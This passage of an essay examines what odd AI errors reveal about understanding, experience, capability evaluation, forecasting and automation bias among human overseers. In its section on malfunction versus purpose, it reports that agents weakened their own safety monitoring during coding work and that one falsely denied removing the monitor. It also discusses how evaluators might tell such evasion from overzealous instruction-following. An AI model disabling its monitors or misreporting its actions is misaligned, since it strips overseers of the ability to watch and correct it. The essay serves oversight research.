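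The distinction doesn't excuse every failure. Firestone discusses image classifiers that had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly better than chance after a million. Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted set of answers could explain this, so Firestone concludes that those networks really lacked something.

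Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that when critics judge machines, they often define an ability by the human version of it and then exaggerate how good humans are at it. He calls this anthropofabulation. For example, critics say that a child can learn about an object from a single encounter while a network needs thousands of images. But Buckner estimates that ten minutes with a new toy could give an infant tens of thousands of training examples, counting different viewing angles and memories replayed during sleep.

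Buckner leaves language aside, but his point also applies to the dead cow example. Many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, answer two, although they know it was Noah. They answer the question they expected and miss the false assumption in the one they were asked. GPT-3's mistake is more extreme, but it should be compared with how people actually answer, not with an ideal person who catches every trick question.

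Buckner also warns that critics can keep adding words like "real" or "genuine" to the name of an ability whenever a machine meets the previous standard for it. Marcus anticipated this complaint and replied that his criteria had stayed the same since his 2019 book with Davis.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways of judging language models unfairly. One is to assume that a failure always shows a missing competence, when something incidental to the task may have caused it. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful method because people use a different one. For example, a model can add if its procedure is fully general, even if that procedure is unfamiliar to us.

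Models can fail for incidental reasons, such as the form of the question. They often do better when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers ask which sentence is better English. The amount of computation also matters. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when given more rounds.

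The danger of excusing a model's errors is that a defender can always suggest another excuse. Language models did well on puzzles that ask how one string of letters changes into another, but worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics took this as evidence that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Defenders answered that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models were bad at. Such an excuse is credible only if performance recovers once the obstacle is removed, for instance by letting the model use a program that counts.

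Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct check is to look inside the model for the mechanism that failed. But Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, fed noisy geographical coordinates, mixed with irrelevant data, into a small untrained network and could still extract a rough world map from its internal activity. Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it, let alone that it understands geography.

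### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

It can be hard to tell what a failure is evidence of, as the best-known strange error shows. For a long time, most chatbots answered that "strawberry" contains two *r*s. A six-year-old can get this right, so the mistake looked like proof that the chatbots did not understand what they were saying.

The word "strawberry" is typically split into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and each token reaches the language model as a number. The first token contains one *r* and the last contains two, but the numbers don't include this information. The model can use the spelling of each token only if it has learned it from other text. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that a model could therefore be perfect at counting and still miscount the letters.

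Fluent English speakers have a similar problem if someone asks how many times their tongue touches the roof of their mouth when they say "strawberry". They say the word easily but have never needed to remember it as a series of tongue movements, so most would have to say it slowly and count.

Something similar works for models. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), ChatGPT gave the right answer when the user asked it to list the letters first and then count the *r*s in the list. So it could spell the word and count to three, but didn't do both when it had to answer immediately. This fits the idea of an incidental obstacle well.

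Researchers still disagree about the cause of these errors. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that errors were concentrated in letters that occur more than once in a word, and concluded that the main problem was counting, not the tokens. If so, the error is fair evidence that the models were poor at counting. On either account, it has almost no bearing on whether they knew what a strawberry is or could follow an argument about one.

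A correct answer can also mislead, because a model may have memorised it without learning to count letters in general. By November 2025, the leading models correctly answered the original question of how many *r*s are in "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that small changes, such as misspelling the word with an extra *r*, still led some of them to answer wrongly. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself.

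### When an error counts against understanding

Marcus and his critics could agree on a rule for weighing errors, even if they disagree about the results. An error counts against understanding only to the extent that it is more likely without understanding than with it. In the form of Bayes' rule:

odds of understanding after the error = odds before × P(error, given understanding) / P(error, given no understanding)

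Suppose a model that knows what strawberries are miscounts the letters in "strawberry" 60% of the time, and one that doesn't know miscounts them 70% of the time. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a model knows what strawberries are should lower that estimate to 46% after seeing it miscount. Suppose also that a model that understands death says a dead cow will live again 1% of the time, and one that doesn't understand it says so 10% of the time. After that answer, a 50% estimate that the model understands death should drop to 9%. But if models that understand death also tend to play along with silly questions, and so give this answer 5% of the time, the estimate should drop only to 33%.

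These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is mostly about the first probability, how often a system that understands would make the error anyway. Everyone has a rough idea of this probability for people, because they have seen what many competent people get wrong. Applying the human figure to a machine is what Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. Researchers can get a better figure by finding systems that reliably solve new problems in a field and checking how often they also make the strange error.

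**Loops** of repeated text are weak evidence of whether a model understands, because it can get stuck in one however much it had understood beforehand. Its answer up to that point is better evidence. An agent that repeats a failed command is somewhat different, because understanding a task includes noticing that an action has failed and trying something else. An agent that understands should therefore do this more often. Nine identical attempts are reasonable evidence that the agent isn't tracking its progress, though it may still understand the code it is trying to run.

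**Banality** is even weaker evidence that understanding is missing. Even a knowledgeable doctor may answer a stranger's vague question at a party by recommending more sleep and a visit to the GP. The better test is to supply the missing details. If the job hunter living with their parents explains that they have interviews every morning and can't sleep, and the advice stays the same, the second answer is much stronger evidence than the first.

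**Contradictions** may be the most serious errors, because a system that works out its answers from one consistent picture of a situation should rarely contradict itself. How much they count depends on where they occur. If a model gives different answers in separate attempts, it may only have been unsure, with random selection picking among its guesses. If it contradicts something from much earlier in a conversation, its memory may have failed.

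Even a contradiction within one answer can be weaker evidence against understanding than it seems. In the logic puzzle that Swoopes and colleagues used, one of GPT-4's answers first named Keira and then ended, correctly, with Clarissa. A model that writes one token at a time, with no chance to reason first, has to name somebody before it has worked anything out, so the first name may have been a guess and the last the result of the reasoning in between. GPT-4o's rhymes are harder to explain this way. It could state the rule and could tell that its words broke it, so it had what it needed to revise them. At best, it understood rhyme schemes well enough to judge words by them, but not well enough to write with them in one go.

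### What later models achieved

Language models have now done serious mathematics, so anyone who inferred from such errors that they never would was wrong. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported results on ten more long-standing problems, in fields from coding theory to group theory.

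On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, Christopher Sogge's 1991 proposal that, roughly, waves can't stay extremely concentrated for long. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The models produced the final proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, was ready the next day.

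By the rule above, this is very strong evidence of understanding, at least of the relevant mathematics. The models can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and fluent wording can't make Lean accept a flawed one. There are so many possible arguments that even if a system used the checker to find proofs by trial and error, as a sceptic could suggest, it would need a good sense of which ones are promising. That sense is much of what mathematicians mean by understanding a problem.

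The proofs don't show that GPT-3 understood death or that GPT-4o understood rhyme, because the newer models had different training and far more time to reason. Marcus's 2022 claim was about large models of the existing kind, with more data and no other changes, so it may be true of those. His prediction that odd failures would be easy to find has also held up fairly well, judging by the strawberry variants of November 2025.

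The record undermines the inference from odd failures to a general lack of understanding. Within a year of those failures on misspelled fruit, models from one of the same companies were settling famous conjectures. This suggests that strange errors can be fairly common in systems that understand a lot, and so are weaker evidence of missing understanding than they would be in a person. The case would be stronger if someone gave the spelling questions to the models that found the proofs and they failed too.

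A model that understands mathematics also needn't understand other things. It could prove Sogge's conjecture and still be very bad at judging whether a grieving customer wants a refund or an apology. An error in that conversation is evidence about how well the model judges what people want, and the proof does little to weaken that evidence.

### Errors and experience

Even if an error showed that a chatbot lacked understanding, it wouldn't follow that the chatbot lacked experience, because either might exist without the other. A frog, for example, might feel pain even though it has never understood a sentence.

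A more direct argument against AI systems having minds is that they are inconsistent. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses the objection that language models aren't unified agents. A model can sound like a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in the next, with different opinions and apparently different wishes. If experience requires a subject, and no single subject is behind all these characters, then perhaps the model doesn't experience anything.

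Chalmers takes seriously the objection that AI models are too disunified to be conscious, but he doesn't think it is decisive. People can also be quite disunified, as in dissociative identity disorder, and still be conscious. One model might also support several conscious subjects instead of none, and developers could build more unified models.

If the candidate for having experiences is the whole model, opposite opinions in two conversations look like evidence of disunity. If the candidate is whatever exists during a single conversation, those opinions are no stranger than two people disagreeing. Contradictions within one conversation are more relevant, but people who are dreaming, delirious or living with advanced dementia often contradict themselves, and few would conclude that they feel nothing. Having experiences doesn't seem to require consistent beliefs, so a contradiction is at most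 weak evidence that a system lacks experiences.

Contradictions matter when they concern the system's own feelings. Suppose a chatbot says that it dreads being switched off and, a minute later, that it has no feelings. At least one statement is false, so neither is worth much as testimony. The contradiction removes a possible reason to believe that the chatbot feels dread, but it gives no reason to rule that out.

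Humanlike behaviour in an AI system, including humanlike mistakes, mostly doesn't count as evidence of experience, for a reason given by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, a co-author of the study on ChatGPT and advice-taking. When an injured animal tends its wound or gives up food to avoid a shock, researchers can treat this as some evidence of pain, because the animal hasn't learned from human writing how a creature in pain behaves. Language models learn from enormous amounts of such writing, so they can reproduce the signs that people use to recognise feelings whether or not they have any. Birch calls this the gaming problem in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). It involves no intention to deceive, since learning to predict human text is enough to produce these signs.

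In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) makes a related point about people who conclude that human minds must work like language models. Similar language doesn't imply that similar processes produced it, whether people are drawing conclusions about models from humans or about humans from models.

The gaming problem applies to errors too. A chatbot that corrects its own typing mistake, or sounds flustered and apologises, is doing what people do in the text it learned from. Errors that no person would make have mechanical explanations that work equally well whether or not the system has experiences. Gemini's loops of self-criticism have both humanlike and mechanical features. The many despairing remarks programmers have written about their own code can explain the words, and the mechanism that produces loops can explain the repetition. Some readers see distress in these loops and others see a broken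 machine, but the loops would look much the same in either case.

An error could still matter indirectly under a particular theory of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when its content is available to many processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. If an agent correctly reports an obstacle and then acts as if it had never noticed it, the agent might not be sharing information in this way. But people also sometimes fail to act on what they have just said. Researchers who accept the theory can also examine how information moves through the system instead of guessing from its mistakes.

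## Underestimating capable systems in oversight

Misjudging what a chatbot understands usually does its user little harm, but it can matter much more to the people who oversee AI systems. They evaluate what a system can do, forecast what it and its successors will do, and supervise it in use. For example, a company might release a model because it failed a test of dangerous skills, or a government might put off a law because those skills seem a decade away. If the model failed only because it got stuck in a loop, both decisions would rest on an underestimate of its ability.

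### What a failed attempt shows

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can repair a certain kind of software fault. Unknown to her, it loops in 90% of its attempts and makes the repair in the other 10%. If the attempts are independent and *p* is the success rate, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An evaluator who watches five attempts will see no success 59% of the time, whereas twenty attempts will yield at least one success 88% of the time. The table shows how this varies with the success rate:

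| True success rate | No success in 5 attempts | No success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |
| 30% | 17% | under 0.1% |

Five failures are weak evidence that the agent can't do the repair at all. If the evaluator began by thinking it equally likely that the agent never succeeds and that it succeeds 10% of the time, five failures should lower the probability of the 10% success rate from 50% to 37%, and twenty should lower it to 11%. Five identical loops may convince an observer far more than they should, because they look like the behaviour of a machine that will never do anything else.

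More attempts help only if something varies between them. If the agent loops because the evaluator gave it the wrong instructions for a tool, it may fail every time, and she would learn little more from a hundred attempts than from five. She would have to find the cause and fix it.

### Failures that evaluators try to fix

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability, and it includes better prompts, access to tools, and software that helps an agent plan and revise its work. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that evaluators who skip this work may badly underestimate what a model can do, or what a skilled user could get it to do. It cites research in which elicitation matched the performance gain from using five to twenty times as much computation in training. The institute's checklist includes finding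 and fixing egregious failures.

METR (2024), a research group that evaluates AI models, divides failures into three kinds in its guidelines on which ones to fix. Spurious failures, such as a bug that cuts off the agent's instructions, have little to do with ability and are easy to fix on almost any task. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs are failures that are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may hurt performance on others.

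The guidelines let evaluators fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch it and continue the run, or count the run as a success. Evaluators should try to reduce real failures by improving the agent on a set of practice tasks, but leave any that remain in the final test uncorrected. They can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

An agent stuck in a loop could be showing what METR calls a spurious failure, a tradeoff or a real failure. METR lists repeatedly choosing the same unhelpful action as spurious and persisting too long with an unpromising strategy as a tradeoff, presumably because an agent that gives up sooner will also abandon some strategies that would have worked. Forgetting the goal or struggling to use earlier information counts as a real failure, and either could make an agent repeat itself. Someone who only watches the loop can't tell which of these is happening.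 Adding a reminder for the agent to try something else after two failures would give her better evidence.

METR's signs of a spurious failure resemble the features that make a machine seem mindless. An attentive person with no specialist knowledge can spot and correct the mistake, and the agent repeatedly makes it in the same direction. So the silliest-looking failures may be among the least informative about what a model could do with a little help. But METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether its categories work as expected.

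METR's guidelines also suggest that evaluators check for a problem with the elicitation if an agent often fails even relatively easy tasks. Someone who projects human difficulty onto AI would instead see those failures as a sign of incompetence, as they would in a person.

To find these problems, evaluators have to read what the agent did as well as its score. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 transcripts from safety tests for refusals, faulty use of tools and distinctive kinds of failure. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators can underestimate an agent if they miss fixable failures, but can also overestimate it if they treat real failures as spurious. Counting a run as a success after a patch assumes that the agent would have completed the rest of the task, which is generous if it hadn't reached the hard part.

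### When a better setup changes the result

Limiting how long an agent can work in an evaluation can also hide its ability. Evaluators usually set a token budget, the number of tokens the agent may use before they stop it. An agent that was making progress when its budget ran out scores zero, the same as an agent that made no progress.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a model's token budget can affect its results in cybersecurity tests. AISI estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. The larger budget raised the horizon at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. On an exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer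 than 30 million tokens.

A fixed token budget distorts results most on long tasks, which generally need more tokens. Evaluators may see a model succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and conclude that it can't sustain long work, when in fact they stopped it partway through. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the company Irregular, similarly concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

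Larger token budgets don't always help much, though. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from the usual level to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions from many subjects. Nearly doubling the already large budget on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points, and a far larger budget also added about 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations. METR (2026) sensibly suggests using a raw score if extra spending hardly changes it, and otherwise using a measure that takes spending into account.

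McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer on five of the benchmarks. Crediting any correct submission, rather than only the first, raised scores by 6 points (on advanced mathematics) to 17 points (on Humanity's Last Exam). The researchers ended a run when another model judged at least three consecutive submissions equivalent, to keep loops from wasting the budget.

Part of the improvement depended on help that users rarely have. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. These results are strong evidence that a single failure can understate a model's ability, but weaker evidence that an ordinary user would benefit from the extra ability. AISI also notes from joint testing with other institutes that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

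### When reliability is what matters

The looping agent succeeds once in ten attempts. An employer who needs a repair tonight and can run it only once is right to give the job to somebody else. Its record is enough to rule it out, so she may not care whether it is mindless.

The same agent could be useful if she can check its work cheaply. Suppose each attempt costs $2 and an automatic test shows whether the repair worked. Running the agent until it succeeds would take ten attempts and cost $20 on average, which may be far less than a programmer charges. Without such a test, she would need somebody to inspect each attempt, which could wipe out the saving.

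The results from McFadyen and colleagues show that a model can be able to reach an answer without being able to deliver it. When models got no feedback and the researchers counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The lower figure is more relevant to a patient asking a medical question, because she needs the model to settle on the good answer.

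For dangerous abilities, even one success in twenty attempts may be too many. A criminal who can try repeatedly, and can tell when an attempt has worked, doesn't need a reliable agent. The forum checklist *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts when this is relevant to the threat, as it is for coding. But nineteen failed break-ins might alert the people defending a system, so low reliability can limit some kinds of misuse. AISI now reports reliability separately from the hardest tasks a model can complete, so readers can use whichever figure fits their decision.

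### Forecasts

An evaluation that underestimates current systems can also make progress look slower. Using budgets of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the time horizon of the leading models on its cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. With budgets of 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. Forecasters who relied on the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' current abilities and how fast they were improving.

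A failure can also mislead forecasters if they take it for a lasting limit. In late 2023, models succeeded at hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time, according to AISI. The success rate later rose above 40%. The early failures were good evidence about those models but little help in predicting how soon later ones would improve.

The closest documented example of a forecaster revising a supposed limit of AI comes from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He had also thought they might be unsuited to the task, because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge.

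By August 2026 de Neufville had changed his mind. AI agents held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting tournament, including first place, and a research institute had found them statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake in the subject, but the tournament results don't depend on his opinion.

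De Neufville mentions two odd failures that models have overcome: miscounting the letters in "strawberry" and giving probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Miscounting letters has almost nothing to do with forecasting, but the probability errors directly affect it, since nobody can sensibly use a forecast that gives two rival candidates a 70% chance each. He doesn't present either failure as the reason for his earlier doubts, so his case shows that an apparent limit disappeared quickly, but not that odd failures had led him to believe in it.

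The evidence that people underestimated AI progress in general is much stronger. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with predictions by AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Most of the predictions underestimated progress, though the experts did better than the other two groups. Todd's predictions were also too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

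The largest error concerned unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, was around 2054. But Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027.

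Odd failures could have contributed to these errors, but Todd gives other reasons for his own. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he misjudged how quickly a benchmark score can rise from a low start. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That last reason resembles a belief that models lack real understanding, but it doesn't depend on any strange mistake.

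Gary Marcus may be a better example, because he had long cited strange failures as evidence that language models lack a model of the world. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, forecast such progress in mathematics in July 2025, and Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Todd doesn't give Marcus's reasons, so even this case doesn't establish that strange failures led him to the wrong prediction.

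The public may also underestimate AI because of the systems they use. *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use. Free versions often limit access to the strongest models, so many people could be judging AI by weaker ones. Some of them will have better systems at work, though, and the figure doesn't measure what people think of the systems they use.

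There is little evidence on whether people who use free or weaker models rate AI lower. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 users of seven chatbot platforms because no systematic study had used the same questions to compare satisfaction and frustrations across platforms. A clear difference between paying and non-paying users would still be hard to interpret, since people who already think highly of AI are probably more willing to pay for it. A better study would give a random subset of participants a stronger model for a month, then ask all participants what they expect AI to be able to do in two years.

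### Malfunction or purpose

A person supervising a deployed agent has to interpret its individual actions, often quickly. If the agent breaks a rule, she has to decide whether it malfunctioned or acted for a purpose, and a wrong answer could leave a serious problem in place.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while doing routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it hadn't removed the monitor. OpenAI said the behaviour could be an example of what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but that it didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation".

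According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. These cases don't show which explanation is correct, because either would produce repeated incidents.

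The agents' deliberation doesn't settle the question either. An agent that considers a safeguard before removing it hasn't overlooked it, but it could have misjudged what its instructions allowed. The false denial is more worrying, because it could have kept the user from finding out. But language models also misdescribe their work when there is nothing to hide, so it would help to know how often the same agent misreports harmless changes.

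An experiment could separate the two explanations better than the original incident can. Researchers could ask an agent 100 times to rebuild a program to match a template that lacks the program's safety monitor and its harmless usage counter. If the agent removes each 30 times, it is probably copying the template too literally. If it removes the monitor 30 times but the counter only 3 times, something about monitoring seems to affect its choice. Even this result would need some caution, because an agent that recognised the test might behave differently. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

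The overseer can act before knowing which explanation is right. Making monitors harder for agents to switch off, as OpenAI is trying to do, helps in either case. Other fixes depend on the cause. Clearer instructions might be enough for an agent that misunderstood its permissions, but they might not help with one that tends to avoid being watched.

A history of silly failures might lead overseers to dismiss suspicious behaviour as another harmless mistake. Somebody who saw an agent run the same failed command nine times yesterday may find it hard to believe that it evaded a monitor today. This would be a poor inference, because a system with jagged abilities can fail at easy tasks and still succeed at hard ones. Overseers could also make the opposite mistake and see intent where there is none, since the experiments with cheating robots showed that people readily attribute intentions to a machine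 that breaks the rules.

No study seems to have tested the argument that people oversee a system less closely when they think it is mindless. The nearest experiments, such as those with the diagram tool and Dewey, measured reliance, which doesn't show how closely people would have supervised the system. If anything, someone who thinks an agent is stupid might check its work more often.

Overseers who doubt an agent's competence might inspect every line of code it writes for mistakes but spend little time checking whether it respects its permissions, because they don't expect it to have goals that conflict with theirs.

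Researchers could test this by showing professional programmers an agent's failures before asking them to review records of its work. Half would see it fail by looping, and half would see it fail equally often through reasonable-looking mistakes. Both groups would review the same records, which would include an ordinary coding error and an action that switched off a safety check. The researchers would count how many people reported each problem and ask whether they thought the agent had switched off the check by accident or on purpose. The programmers would also rate the agent's agency before the review, which would help show whether any difference between the groups came from how much of a mind they saw in it.

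## Overtrusting fluent systems in oversight, and what helps

A programmer who thinks an agent is stupid will probably check its code closely. After six months of tidy, working code from the same agent, she may only skim its next change. Skimming catches most obvious mistakes, so any she misses are likely to be in code that looks correct.

Catching errors is part of the job for doctors who check suggested diagnoses, people who review code and documents, and raters, who score a model's answers so that developers can train or evaluate it. Unlike most lay users, they usually know enough to spot a mistake, but they don't always use that knowledge. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Researchers first described it in aviation, well before today's chatbots.

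### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. The term appears in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some for education, asylum cases and medical devices. Companies that provide such a system must enable its overseers to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much (European Commission, *Article 14*).

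None of this applies yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their designs change significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

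Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that Article 14 assigns the duty to the right party. It makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, but the bias also depends on the overseer's motivation and on how their organisation works. A software company can display a warning, for example, but it can't give a caseworker more than three minutes per file. The requirement would also be hard to enforce, because in many cases nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have decided. And the law requires only that overseers can be aware of the bias, which may not prevent it.

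### How a system with fewer errors can let more through

Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 outputs, and reviewers catch 90% of odd errors and 40% of fluent ones. These are invented numbers:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Odd errors made | 80 | 5 |
| Odd errors missed | 8 | 0.5 |
| Fluent errors made | 20 | 45 |
| Fluent errors missed | 12 | 27 |
| All errors made | 100 | 50 |
| All errors missed | 20 | 27.5 |

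System B makes half as many errors as System A, but more errors get past the reviewers. They find 80 errors in System A's outputs and only 22 or 23 in System B's, so they might think that errors have fallen by almost three quarters, when they have fallen only by half.

System B does worse because it makes more than twice as many fluent errors as System A. Removing odd errors alone would not produce this result. If System B made 5 odd errors and only 20 fluent ones, the same reviewers would miss 12 or 13 in total, fewer than with System A.

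The catch rates might change, though. An odd error can prompt a reviewer to reread the rest of a document and perhaps find a fluent one. Reviewers who rarely find anything may also start to read faster. If they caught only 20% of fluent errors, they would miss 36 or 37 of System B's errors instead of 27 or 28.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gives a mathematical argument for why reviewers might make less effort as a system becomes more accurate. In his model, a careful check always finds the right answer but takes effort, so the reviewer checks only when she is unsure enough of the system's answer. As a simplified example, suppose a check is worth the effort only when the chance of an error is above 10%. If the system is right 80% of the time, she checks every answer and no errors get through. If it is right 95% of the time, she checks none, and 50 errors get through in every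 1,000 answers.

Skipping the checks is reasonable for the reviewer. She gets 95% of the value of a perfect record without any effort, compared with 90% if she checks, after subtracting the effort. The problem arises when a missed error harms somebody else, such as a patient, much more than it harms her. The benefit of effort is also smaller in practice than in the model, since real reviewers can read carefully and still be wrong.

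### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications for a role that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each applicant had done on a maths test. Three groups received recommendations from AI systems that were right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time, and he told them these figures. A fourth group had no AI.

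The recruiters first judged four applications alone. Those in the AI groups then judged eight more with the AI. After each application, the recruiters learned whether they had been right. The results below cover the next 32 applications. I added Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for the group without AI. The score runs from 1 to 10 and gives more credit for right decisions when the recruiter felt sure.

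| AI accuracy | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Score with confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The evidence that recruiters did worse with the better AI is fairly weak. The share of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the 75% and 85% systems (p = 0.52), and the difference in the score that took confidence into account was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application, although they didn't click on significantly more information.

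The averages also give a rough estimate of how many of the AI's errors recruiters accepted. Per 100 applications, the weaker AI was wrong about 25 times, and recruiters seem to have followed it in only one or two of those cases. The better AI was wrong about 15 times, and they seem to have followed it in about seven. As with Systems A and B, people accepted more errors from the system that made fewer. But recruiters with the weaker AI also rejected more of its correct recommendations (about 23, compared with 18), so the totals were close. Small inaccuracies in the averages would change these estimates considerably.

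Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the experiment, which is that recruiters with the better AI would have been right more often if they had always followed it. That AI would have been right 85% of the time alone, but recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong overruled it in 15% of cases. Collins also doubts that the result would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the two systems differed in several phrases as well as in the accuracy figure.

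Telling the recruiters to trust the better AI less might have helped them catch more of its errors, but they were already rejecting too many of its correct answers.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

Clinical studies more consistently find that wrong advice does harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

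Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The effect on those three cases was probably about twice as large as the overall difference. If both groups did equally well on the other three, doctors scored about 62% when the advice was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations.

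This suggests that being aware of the problem, as Article 14 requires, doesn't solve it. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show that the training was useless. It also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

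Experience offers some protection against overtrusting AI systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

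Those suggestions were categories on a standard scale, with no persuasive prose, so people can evidently defer to a machine even without fluent wording. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that fluent language could plausibly make automation bias worse, but that none of the studies it covers tested this directly. The trial in Pakistan didn't test it either, since nobody received the same errors in clumsy wording.

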